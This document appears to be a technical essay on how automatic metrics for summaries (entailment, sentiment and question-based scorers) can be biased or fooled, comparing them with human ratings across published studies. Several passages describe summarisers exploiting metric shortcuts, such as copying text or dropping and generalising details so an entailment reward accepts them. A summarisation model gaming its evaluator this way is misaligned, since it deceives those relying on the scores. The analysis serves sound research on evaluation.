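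| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random choice | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement predicted new preferences best. It also matched the experts most closely on relevance, but on consistency it was far behind the model trained on the clearest comparisons. A summariser could therefore get a high score from it by choosing important content while getting some of the facts wrong. The experiment trained only one model on each selection, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

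### Errors that favour one summariser

A classifier can correctly rank the summaries within each of two systems, A and B, and still rank the systems themselves in the wrong order. In this invented example, both systems summarise the same three documents, and quality and score each run from 0 to 1.

| Document | Quality of A | Score of A | Quality of B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
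| 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

If a classifier scores system A's summaries at 0.65 plus half their quality and system B's at 0.35 plus half their quality, the scores rise exactly in step with quality within each system, so summary-level agreement is perfect. But when B's summary is better by 0.2 on every document, A still gets the higher score on every document, because B's lead adds only 0.1 to its score while A gets a bonus of 0.3 unrelated to quality. A might get such a bonus by copying long passages, for example, if the classifier mistakes copying for faithfulness.

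Checking the classifier on A's summaries alone, or on each system separately, would not have revealed the problem. Pooling all six summaries reveals it, with a correlation of −0.48. Researchers can catch a bonus by comparing scores with human ratings across systems, and a sample of ratings from each system can also help them correct for it.

A classifier's errors can also make its ranking of individual summaries unreliable without harming its ranking of systems. Suppose the errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single score is then a poor guide to whether a summary's quality is 0.5 or 0.7, but the average over 100 summaries has a standard error of only 0.03. Averaging does not reduce a systematic bonus of 0.3. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), on natural language generation, found that older metrics were reasonable guides to systems but unreliable on single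 sentences. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) likewise concludes that a metric's measured performance depends heavily on whether researchers test it on systems or on individual texts.

Durmus and colleagues found that the copying shortcut affects the ranking of real systems. Across all pairs of the 16 summarisers, DAE agreed with the human ratings about which was more faithful 80% of the time, FactCC 79%, and density 81%. They then looked only at systems that copied relatively little and still scored above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, which included the best abstractive summarisers of the time. On pairs of these systems, DAE and FactCC were each right only 38% of the time and density 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

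They also tried to remove the shortcut by training a new classifier on FactCC's data alongside a second network. The second network tried to predict density from the classifier's internal representation, and they adjusted the classifier to make that prediction fail. The new classifier correctly ranked 85% of all pairs and 59% of the pairs that the others had ranked incorrectly. Without the second network, the same classifier scored 78% and 28%, so the gain came from discouraging the shortcut. Still, 59% is not much better than chance. The human ratings of these systems were close together, so some of the human rankings may also be wrong.

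Deutsch and colleagues think that every score computed without a reference summary is biased towards particular summaries. Such a score depends only on the document and the summary, so for each document some possible summary must have the highest score. No other summariser could outscore a program that always found that summary. Other summarisers would score well by producing similar output, and one that wrote better summaries would score lower because they were different.

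One study's main example for summaries is QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether each text can answer the questions drawn from the other. The study built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever sentence of the article raised the score most. These summaries had higher QuestEval scores than every system in SummEval and in a second collection, REALSumm, but in REALSumm they were among the worst by ROUGE-2. Systems whose summaries were more similar to these tended to have higher QuestEval scores, with an average correlation of 0.88. Nearly all the systems also had higher QuestEval scores than the human-written references.

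The formal argument shows less than it seems to. A careful reader who has the article and the summary but no reference has the same information as the metric, and the summary this reader would rate highest is the best one. So the bias must come from the metric's errors, not from the missing reference. It is also unsurprising that systems outscored the references in SummEval, since its experts had rated those references below the first three sentences of the article. Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of their optimised summaries, and they acknowledge that they used ROUGE as a substitute.

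It is harder to dismiss their narrower point that a metric's errors are likely to favour summarisers trained on the same data as the metric's underlying model. They found less of this bias in a translation metric trained on human judgements. They advise using reference-free scores to diagnose how a system behaves, not to decide which system is best.

### When a biased metric beats a small human study

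Human ratings also contain errors. Suppose that readers would on average rate system B's summaries 0.1 points above system A's on a five-point scale, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With 50 ratings per system, the standard error of the difference is √(2/50) = 0.2, and a study would wrongly rank A above B about 31% of the time. With 400 ratings per system, the error rate would be about 8%. A metric that orders nine out of ten such pairs correctly is more reliable than the smaller study and slightly less reliable than the larger one.

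Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured the trade-off between human ratings, which they treat as unbiased but noisy, and automatic metrics, which they treat as biased but stable. In machine translation, BERTScore picked the better of two systems as reliably as a study with about 600 human judgements of each. Detecting a small difference, such as one point on a 100-point scale, would take at least 10,000 human judgements, even from an annotator who always gave each translation its correct score.

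Metrics did much worse on summaries than on translations. Wei and Jia averaged the SummEval experts' ratings over the four qualities and estimated how often each metric would rank the wrong one of two summarisers higher, given unlimited documents to score. The error was 29% for a version of ROUGE, 34% for BERTScore (compared with 9% in translation) and 38% for SUPERT, which needs no reference summary. By the same method, repeating the expert study would put the wrong summariser ahead in about 5% of pairs.

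More documents would barely have reduced the metrics' error, because chance accounted for less than one percentage point of it. None of the three metrics is a sentiment or entailment classifier, so the exact figures don't carry over to those classifiers. But they show that a metric's advantage over a small human study depends on how biased the metric is for the task. A metric that beats 600 human judgements in translation may match far fewer for summaries.

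The comparison also assumes that people are unbiased. If raters all prefer longer summaries, a larger study will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Wei and Jia note that professional linguists and crowdworkers score translations differently, so a metric can look better or worse depending on whose judgement counts as correct.

### How human disagreement limits measured agreement

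A perfect metric would not match human answers perfectly, because people disagree with one another. Suppose that one of two summaries is truly better and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Gooding and Mansoor give an agreement rate of 72% for the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, which corresponds to a probability p ≈ 0.83 that a rater is right. A perfect metric agrees with a rater exactly when the rater is right, so it would match a single rater only 83% of the time. This limit is 77% for the hardest comparisons, on which people agreed about 65% of the time, and 89% for the easiest, on which they agreed about 80% of the time.

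Using several raters per comparison raises the limit. On the same assumptions, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time and should agree with one more rater 78% of the time. Gooding and Mansoor report that using a majority of three raises agreement to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

Correlations have a similar limit. If each rating is the true quality plus independent noise, and two raters' scores correlate at ρ, a perfect metric can correlate with one rater at √ρ at most. For example, if ρ is 0.49, the limit is 0.7. Averaging over many summaries reduces the noise but doesn't remove the limit. Wei and Jia estimate that a metric that always identified the better summariser would still appear wrong on 4.5% of the SummEval pairs.

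These calculations assume that a right answer exists. Gooding and Mansoor print one comparison in which 22 raters split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip. No metric can agree with a randomly chosen rater more than half the time on that pair, and giving both summaries the same score would be most sensible.

SEAHORSE raters gave the same answer about attribution 73% of the time, so by the formula above, even a perfect metric would match one rater only about 84% of the time. The prompted models in Gehrmann's results matched the human answers 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as a second rater would have.

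Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, however, agreed with each other 89% of the time. If each matches the human answers 72% of the time and they disagree with those answers independently, they should agree with each other only about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). At 89% agreement, when one model differs from the human answer, the other must also differ about four-fifths of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text. Checking one against the other would therefore provide much less independent evidence than using a second human rater.

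Where both models depart from the raters in the same way, either the raters were wrong or both models were, and the models' agreement alone can't settle which. It can be legitimate to trust a measure over the human judgements first used to support it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People could at first check it only against their sense of touch, but they came to trust it more because different observers read the same value, because samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and because a theory of heat explained why the mercury expanded. So far, agreement between observers is the only one of these kinds of evidence available for the two language models.

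Experts could find out more by checking each disputed summary against its article, statement by statement. Careful checking can resolve much disagreement. When the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, although some may simply have deferred to their colleagues.

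## Measuring whether a summary keeps the sentiment of its source

As the example of the two headphone reviews showed, a positive summary can be right or wrong depending on its source, so classifying the summary alone isn't enough. An evaluator can instead measure the sentiment of both the source and the summary and check whether they match. A negative summary is then not penalised when the review is equally negative.

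Customer reviews suit this check because most of them come with a star rating, so the evaluator already knows roughly how the reviewer felt.

### Sentiment accuracy

Chu and Liu (2019) used such a check for *MeanSum*, a summariser trained without example summaries. MeanSum turns each of eight reviews of the same business into a list of numbers, averages the lists and generates a new review from the average. Chu and Liu later collected 200 human-written summaries for a final test but did not use them in development, so they needed scores they could compute from the reviews alone to choose between versions of the model.

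For *sentiment accuracy*, they trained a separate classifier to predict a review's rating, from one to five stars, from its text. A summary passes if its predicted rating equals the mean rating of its source reviews, rounded to the nearest star. With N summaries, each based on k reviews, the score is the share that pass:

(1/N) Σᵢ [CLF(sᵢ) = round((1/k) Σⱼ rᵢⱼ)].

Here CLF(sᵢ) is the rating the classifier predicts from summary i alone, rᵢⱼ is the reviewer's rating from the jth review it summarises, and the square brackets equal 1 if the two sides match and 0 if they don't. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 have a mean of 4, so the summary scores 1 only if the classifier predicts four stars.

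Chu and Liu developed the model on Yelp reviews of businesses and then applied it unchanged to Amazon product reviews. The table also gives word overlap, the average ROUGE-1 score between a summary and each of its source reviews. All figures are percentages.

| System | Sentiment accuracy, Yelp | Sentiment accuracy, Amazon | Word overlap, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSum | 51.75 | 47.90 | 26.09 |
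| Extractive summariser | 42.95 | 43.86 | 28.59 |
| First sentences of the reviews | 40.69 | 44.90 | 31.64 |
| Review with most overlap with the others | 38.48 | 45.05 | 23.86 |
| Review with least overlap with the others | 30.01 | 38.88 | 13.14 |
| MeanSum before it learned to summarise | 24.44 | 38.04 | 19.68 |

MeanSum has the highest sentiment accuracy on both datasets, but its lead is much smaller on Amazon. There, even the version that had not learned to summarise passes 38% of the time, probably because the products' mean ratings are close together. If most products average four stars, a program that wrote the same four-star review for all of them would pass most of the time. The comparison includes no such program, so we can't tell how far, if at all, MeanSum's 47.90% exceeds what it would score.

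*An Enhanced MeanSum Method For Generating Hotel Multi-Review Summarizations* (Geng, 2020), a student project, shows that a high score can be misleading. With the same formula, MeanSum scored 66.9% on hotel reviews, and the best modified version scored 68.5%. The project's highest score, 83.4%, came from a training run with a learning rate that Geng describes as too large, and the summaries from that run had the least overlap with their sources. Geng also discounts a score of 71.5% for summaries about cleanliness because the ratings in that dataset were so unevenly distributed.

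Chu and Liu asked crowdworkers to rate summaries from 1 to 5. MeanSum averaged 3.91 for agreement with the overall sentiment of the reviews, and the extractive summariser averaged 3.87. MeanSum averaged 3.83 for how well it summarised the information, and the extractive summariser averaged 3.85. Chu and Liu note that the automatic scores rank the systems in the same order, with MeanSum ahead on sentiment and the extractive summariser ahead on word overlap.

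This is weak support for the automatic scores, because the workers rated only two systems on these questions and a random score would order two systems correctly half the time. The differences between their ratings are also tiny. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and each system received 100 ratings, the standard error of the difference is √(2/100), or 0.14, more than three times the 0.04 gap on sentiment. A repeat of the study could easily reverse the order.

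Chu and Liu point out that a summary can also have the right sentiment without being grounded in the reviews. They report word overlap as a sanity check for this, but warn that it favours systems that copy. Neither score gives much protection against ungrounded summaries, as one of their examples shows. Eight reviews of a diner in Pittsburgh averaged four stars, and MeanSum's summary passed the sentiment check because the classifier predicted four stars for it too. But the summary recommends the diner as "a great spot to eat in downtown Phoenix" and praises onion rings that no reviewer mentioned. The wrong city hardly affects word overlap because it is a single word.

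The sentiment check rejects some bad summaries. For a car dealership with an average of two stars, MeanSum generated a five-star review by a customer who had brought in a car "for a Brazilian wax". The summary failed only because its predicted rating didn't match the dealership's average, so it would have passed if the dealership had been highly rated.

### Errors in the predicted ratings

The classifier predicted the correct star rating for 72% of Yelp reviews. If it made mistakes at the same rate on summaries, a perfect summariser would score about 72%, so MeanSum's 51.75% would be closer to the practical maximum than a comparison with 100% suggests. The error rate on summaries may well be different, and measuring it would require people to rate a sample of summaries.

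The 72% is not a strict upper limit either. Some of the classifier's errors probably arise because one person's four-star review can read like another's five-star review. Summaries that were stereotypical examples of each rating might be easier to classify than real reviews, and could then score above 72% without being more faithful to their sources than more natural summaries.

Sentiment accuracy also treats small and large errors alike. Chu and Liu print eight reviews of a Las Vegas nail salon with a mean rating of four stars. Six are enthusiastic, and two come from customers who left without being served. The extractive summary is one of the complaints, and its predicted rating is one star. MeanSum's summary is full of praise, and its predicted rating is five stars. Both count as errors, although the first rating is three stars from the mean and the second is only one star away. Measuring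 the average distance in stars would distinguish them.

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) also avoided the all-or-nothing rule in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* They used the film website Rotten Tomatoes, where staff write a short summary of the critics' reviews of each film and the site reports the percentage that were positive. They estimated each summary's sentiment on a continuous scale with a classifier-like model, then correlated these estimates with the percentages.

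The staff's own summaries reached a correlation of 0.836. Fourteen of the fifteen automatic summarisers did worse, with correlations between 0.439 and 0.788, but GPT-4 reached 0.900. Taken at face value, these results mean that GPT-4 conveyed the critics' verdict better than the staff did. DeYoung and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest it may be because GPT-4's summaries were longer, averaging 133 tokens to the staff's 31. A longer text gives the sentiment model more evidence. The prompt also named the film, so GPT-4 may have drawn on what it had learned in training about the film's reception.

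A correlation misses some errors that sentiment accuracy can detect. If a summariser made every summary one star too positive, the summaries would still become more positive whenever the reviews did, so the correlation would not change. It would also stay the same if the summariser halved every summary's distance from neutral.

DeYoung and colleagues also changed the reviews and looked at how the summaries changed. Even the best models reacted too little to changes in the proportion of positive reviews and too much to changes in the order of the reviews. This kind of test depends less on the accuracy of the sentiment model, because an error that equally affects the summaries from before and after the change cancels out when the evaluator compares them.

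### Reviewers who disagree

Suppose four customers give a restaurant one star and four give it five. The mean is three stars, the same as if all eight had given it three. A classifier would probably predict three stars for a summary such as "It was fine", so the summary would pass, although no reviewer described the restaurant that way.

The accurate summary would say that half the customers loved the restaurant and half hated it. Whether it passed would depend on the classifier's rating, and a classifier trained on individual customers' reviews has seen few sentences like it. Making the classifier more accurate on reviews would not solve the problem, because taking the mean of the ratings discards the disagreement. The standard deviation would preserve some of it: 2 stars if half the customers gave one star and half gave five, and 0 if they all gave the same rating. A single predicted rating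 for the summary can't be compared with that standard deviation, but separate ratings for each opinion in the summary might be.

MeanSum would have difficulty producing the accurate summary in any case, because it is designed to write in the form of a single review, and one customer's review can't easily express a disagreement among eight. Chu and Liu asked the people who wrote their reference summaries to use the same form, writing "This place is expensive" rather than "Users thought this place was expensive". They report that very mixed reviews sometimes lead MeanSum to write contradictory summaries, such as "I'm not a big fan of the food, but the food is great."

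DeYoung and colleagues set a more demanding standard. They think a summary of mixed film reviews should convey that the critics disagreed and give the main points on both sides. The percentage of positive reviews can't fully test this either, because a film could score 50% if half the critics loved it and half hated it, or if they were all lukewarm, with half slightly positive and half slightly negative.

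### Framing changes in summaries by language models

A summary of a single document doesn't have to average the opinions of disagreeing reviewers. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models each summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a *framing change* whenever a summary's label differed from its source's.

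| Model | Framing changes, Amazon reviews | Framing changes, news interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The eight figures average 21.86%, or roughly one summary in five. Reversals between positive and negative affected at most 4% of summaries for any model and dataset, and nearly all the other changes were to or from neutral. On Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 21.2% of Phi-3-mini's summaries and 6% to 7% of the other models'. All four models are weak by the standards of 2026, so these rates may not apply to current models.

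To choose a labeller, Alessa and colleagues had three language models read 500 Amazon reviews and rate each product in stars. They counted one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. GPT-4o-mini did best, matching the category of the reviewer's own rating 92% of the time. They report no such test on summaries or interviews.

Each comparison uses two labels, so an 8% error rate can produce many false framing changes. If every summary kept the framing of its source and labelling errors were independent, exactly one of the two labels would be wrong in 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 15%, of cases. That is close to the rate of framing changes reported for three of the four models on Amazon reviews. The errors are probably not independent, since an ambiguous review tends to have an ambiguous summary, and GPT-4o-mini may misread both in the same way. This would produce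 fewer false changes, so some of the reported changes are presumably real, but the number can't be determined from the published figures. Labelling errors at this rate could not account for Phi-3-mini's 34.5%.

The paper's printed example shows how fine the distinctions can be. A customer likes a tablet's apps and customisation but is disappointed with its storage and is sending it back. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary includes the same likes and complaints and also ends with the return. The labeller marked the review neutral and the summary negative. Many readers would call both negative. If they are right, the summary kept the framing and the review was mislabelled.

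Asking the models to preserve the original sentiment had mixed results. On Amazon reviews, the instruction reduced Phi-3-mini's rate of framing changes from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised Llama-3.2-3B's from 14.9% to 24.0%. Another method made words with negative associations less likely as the model wrote. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered the rate slightly on Amazon reviews, from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised it on news interviews from 21.9% to 24.9%. Suppressing negative words is a poor way to preserve sentiment when the source may be negative.

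### Preference training and neutral summaries

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues argue in two 2026 papers, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* and *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, that training with human preferences makes summaries more neutral and that the KL penalty is the main cause.

The researchers first trained two language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to imitate reference summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on a reward model's score, with the KL penalty β set to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. They kept only source texts with clearly positive or negative sentiment and used versions in eight languages, mostly produced by machine translation. Fixed sentiment classifiers scored the results.

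Their main measure is *sentiment variance*, or how widely the sentiment scores are spread. The researchers interpret a low variance as neutrality. The variance across a dataset doesn't show whether individual summaries match their sources, because shuffling the summaries among the documents would leave it unchanged. The researchers therefore also measure how far the distribution of sentiment in the summaries differs from that in the sources.

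In the multilingual paper, sentiment variance falls from 0.72 in the sources to 0.54 in the summaries for English, and from 0.64 to 0.40 for Hungarian. These figures compare summaries with their sources, not with summaries written before preference training, so they can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of summarising. Krasitskii and colleagues acknowledge that translation may also have contributed to the fall for languages other than English.

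*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* does include the starting model, which had learned only to imitate reference summaries:

| Model | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.210 |
| Preference-trained, β = 0.05 | 0.184 |
| Preference-trained, β = 0.1 | 0.121 |
| Preference-trained, β = 0.2 | 0.073 |

The multilingual paper reports the same trend on a different scale, falling from 0.58 to 0.44 as β rises. Krasitskii and colleagues conclude from this that the penalty suppresses emotional words, because such words are rare and the penalty discourages rare words.

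But the KL penalty penalises changes in how often the model writes a word, not the word's rarity. A trained model that writes "appalling" as rarely as the starting model did is not penalised for it. A stronger penalty should therefore keep the trained model closer to the starting model, and its sentiment variance closer to 0.210. The reported variance moves the other way and is furthest from 0.210 under the strongest penalty.

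The penalty restrains the output distribution as a whole, so a single statistic could move away from its starting value over some range of β. But with a strong enough penalty it must return to 0.210, because the best policy is then the starting model itself. The DPO results have the same problem. There, β also ties the policy to the starting model, yet the variance falls from 0.168 to 0.141 as β rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Neither paper reports the KL divergence between each trained model and the starting model, which would help to show whether the penalty was working as intended.

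Krasitskii and colleagues also tried a modified penalty that charges less for emotional words. With β = 0.1, it raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158 when they cut the charge by 30% and to 0.167 when they cut it by 50%. They take this as support for their explanation, but the modified penalty would encourage emotional words even if the ordinary one had never suppressed them. Suppose the starting model chooses an emotional word 20% of the time and a plain word 80% of the time, and training changes this to 30% and 70%. The ordinary penalty, before multiplying by β, is

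0.3 log(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.8) = 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03.

Halving the penalty on the emotional word changes the total to 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03, so the policy receives a small bonus for using emotional words more often than the starting model did.

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* also claims that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression of emotional words. To get this figure, the researchers split each training update into the parts due to the reward model, the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of updates. They then calculated how much each part raised or lowered the probability of emotional words.

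| Part of the training objective | Share of its effect that is positive | Share of its effect that is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| KL penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| PPO's limit on updates | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the 82% is the negative share of the penalty's own effect, not the penalty's share of all suppression. The corresponding figures for the reward model and PPO's limit are 58% and 75%, and the three add up to 215%, so they can't be shares of one total. The multilingual paper does give shares of the total, and the penalty's is 62%. Even that figure would not explain a fall below the starting model's variance. A penalty on change counteracts whatever the reward has encouraged, so it can have a large negative effect on emotional words that training has made more common.

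*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* interprets the variance inconsistently in other places too. It describes Finnish and Hungarian summaries as more neutral than others, yet their variances of 0.163 and 0.175 are higher than the 0.121 for English. It also reports that abstractive summaries lose the most sentiment, but its table gives them a higher variance than extractive ones.

The paper's small human study avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on the classifiers. Three annotators scored 50 pairs of summaries for how neutral or expressive they were, with lower scores meaning more neutral. The starting model's summaries averaged 3.4, those from ordinary preference training 2.1, and those from training with the modified penalty 2.9. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the scores for individual summaries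 had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about 0.2, far smaller than the gap of 1.3 between the starting model and ordinary preference training.

In this sample, people found the preference-trained summaries more neutral. The study doesn't show that the KL penalty caused this, since a reward model that scored restrained language higher could have had the same effect. It also doesn't show which summaries better matched the sentiment of their sources, because the annotators rated how expressive each summary was, and a summary can be more emotional than the post it describes.

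## Rewarding summaries that an entailment classifier accepts

The summary that placed a Pittsburgh diner in Phoenix passed MeanSum's sentiment check because the check compared only star ratings. An entailment classifier also takes the document as input, so it can in principle detect that no reviewer mentioned Phoenix, and it can give the same headphone summary different scores for the two reviews.

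Entailment is also more closely tied to quality than sentiment is, because every good summary must be supported by its source. A summariser that actually makes fewer unsupported statements has improved in a way that readers care about, whatever the document.

A document can support a summary that leaves out what matters. A copied sentence can be unimportant, and both headphone reviews support the trivial summary "A customer reviewed some headphones". If a document supports a summary, it also supports the same summary with a claim deleted or made vaguer. Even a perfect entailment classifier would therefore never lower a summary's score for losing a detail, and would often raise it. If the score is the only reward, saying less may be the easiest way to raise it. For example, if each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the document fully supports a summary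 with five claims 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and one with two claims 81% of the time.

### Entailment as one of several rewards

When Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained a summariser on CNN/Daily Mail in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores. They therefore multiplied the score by the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference summary. A summary that scores 0.8 but is half as long as the reference gets a reward of 0.4. The ratio has no upper limit, though, so a summary twice as long as the reference doubles its score.

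Pasunuru and Bansal's classifier compared each sentence of the machine's summary with the reference summary rather than the article, and the reward was the average probability of entailment. Using the article had worked less well, probably because the classifier had been trained on much shorter texts. They reasoned that the article supports the reference, so anything that follows from the reference also follows from the article. But the SEAHORSE ratings showed that references often contain statements the article doesn't support. A true statement also gets no reward if the reference omits it.

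They combined entailment with a version of ROUGE that gives extra weight to important words, alternating between the two rewards from one batch to the next, which saved them from choosing weights for a sum. With the entailment reward alone, the average entailment score rose from 27.2% to 29.0%. Training on ordinary ROUGE instead raised it to 28.2%, more than half of that small gain.

Crowdworkers compared 100 summaries from the combined method with those from See and colleagues' 2017 summariser. They preferred the new summary for relevance in 55 cases and the older one in 34. For readability, they preferred the new one in 54 cases and the older one in 33. The comparison can't show how much the entailment reward contributed, because the new summariser was trained with both rewards and the relevance question covered important content, correctness and repetition together.

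### Rewarding the probability of entailment

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used no reference summaries during reinforcement learning and gave the classifier the article instead. The classifier was an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on a public entailment dataset to output "1" if the first text supports the second and "0" if it does not. The reward was the log probability of "1".

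They worked mainly with XSum, where the reference summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article and the document is the rest of the article. The opening sentence often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat, and earlier research had found that the document supported only about 20% of the references. A model trained to imitate the references therefore learns to add information that isn't in the document.

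The policy started as such an imitation model. It wrote a complete summary and received the classifier's reward at the final token, and zero at every earlier one. This single score doesn't show which word caused a low reward. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, explain that ordinary entailment classifiers are unreliable on fragments because they learn from complete sentences. They trained a classifier for unfinished text, which accepts a fragment if some sensible completion of it would be supported. On fragments covering up to about a third of a sentence, its F1 score for finding unsupported text was 27.0, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary version. They use it to steer a model's choice of words as it writes, and suggest token-by-token rewards as future work.

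For a whole summary, the reward that Roit and colleagues used adds up to

(1 − α) log p(x, y) + α log[ρ(y|x)/π(y|x)],

where p(x, y) is the classifier's probability that document x supports summary y, and ρ is the imitation model. The second term is the KL penalty. Dividing everything by 1 − α gives the objective from the earlier sections, with log p as the reward and β = α/(1 − α).

In the formula for the best policy, the factor e^(r/β) then becomes p^(1/β). The exponent 1/β is 9 when α = 0.1 and 4 when α = 0.2, the two values in the main experiments. If the imitation model assigns equal probability to two summaries and the classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.5, the best policy would write the first about 198 times as often as the second with α = 0.1 (1.8⁹), and about 10 times as often with α = 0.2 (1.8⁴).

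If the classifier instead gives the two summaries probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99, the ratio is less than 1.1 in both cases. Unlike the log odds, the log probability can barely increase once the classifier clearly accepts a summary.

The α = 0.1 version is *weakly regularised* and the α = 0.2 version *strongly regularised*. The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words, was also different, at 1 for the weakly regularised version and 0.3 for the strongly regularised one. In separate tests, a lower α and a higher temperature each raised the classifier's scores, so the differences between the two versions reflect both settings.

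### The classifier's pass rate and the raters' answers

Roit and colleagues also used the reward classifier as an evaluation metric. A summary passed if the classifier gave it a probability of entailment above 0.5, and they computed the pass rate on the full XSum test set. For the human evaluation, they used 100 test articles and had three people judge each summary with yes-or-no questions much like SEAHORSE's. The table gives the results for the largest summariser, which has 11 billion parameters. The "filtered" model learned by imitation from only the 60% of training examples that the classifier accepted.

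| Model | Classifier pass rate | Attribution (human) | Main idea (human) | Concise (human) | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Filtered imitation | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Strongly regularised | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Weakly regularised | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 41.8 | 17.7 |
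| Reference summaries | | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | | |

Weakly regularised training raised the classifier's pass rate by 30.7 points and the human attribution rate by 29.3. However, the classifier accepted nearly all of the trained model's summaries, while human raters accepted little more than half. The classifier's pass rate was therefore a good measure of the improvement from training, but it greatly overstated how often the summaries could be trusted.

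The close match between the two gains is partly luck. The strongly regularised model gained 19.2 points on the classifier but only 11.7 from the raters, and the filtered model gained 10.6 and 4.0. The human figures are also uncertain. The paper calculates margins of about 5 points by treating all 300 answers per model as independent, but three people judging the same summary tend to agree. If each summary counts as only one observation, the standard error of the 29.3-point gain is about 6.7 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 42 points. The ratings are still strong evidence that the summaries improved, but they can't establish that a one-point gain on the classifier corresponds to a one-point gain in human ratings.

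A second automatic score supports the same conclusion. Q², a question-based metric similar to QuestEval that was not used in training, rose from 41.1 to 54.8.

On Reddit posts there was less room to improve, because the imitation model already had a pass rate of 94.1%. Training raised it to 99.4%. The summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences reached 94.6%. But only the model that reached 99.4% was trained on the classifier's score, and the paper gives no human ratings for this comparison.

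### Shorter summaries with fewer details

Roit and colleagues thought the reward might encourage copying or uninformative summaries, and they measured both. The weakly regularised model's summaries were 18% shorter than the imitation model's. The share of their words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but density, the typical length of a copied passage, rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. The model used more of the article's vocabulary without copying whole phrases. One would expect the higher share if the model had stopped inventing names and numbers.

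ROUGE-1 fell by 3.6 points. Raters found fewer than a quarter of this dataset's reference summaries fully supported, so a model has to move away from the references to become more faithful. On another dataset, the same drop might be a warning sign.

More surprisingly, the raters also found that the weakly regularised model's summaries captured the main idea more often than the imitation model's (78.0% against 61.6%) and were concise more often (61.0% against 35.0%). They found nearly all the summaries from both models comprehensible. The reward does not measure whether a summary captures the main idea, and the general argument about entailment suggests that training should have made the summaries less informative.

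The instructions to raters partly explain this. A summary counted as concise only if it left out details that weren't central to the article, so a model that drops risky details improves on both attribution and concision. Raters also had to answer "no" on the main idea if a summary contradicted the article so badly that the main idea was lost, so fixing such errors would improve the answers on both attribution and the main idea.

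Roit and colleagues tracked the summaries of 200 articles as the strongly regularised model was trained, and studied 60 cases in which the classifier's decision changed, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the later summary had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced something specific with something broader. For example, one summary first said that two astronauts had "landed in Florida" and later that they had "returned to Earth". In 16 cases the later summary made a different claim, and in 8 it named a different person or thing.

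Some summaries changed in more than one way, which makes it hard to tell which change satisfied the classifier. One early summary reported that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a three-year-old boy's death at a water park. The later version, which the classifier accepted, left out the suspected crime but also gave the boy's age as four.

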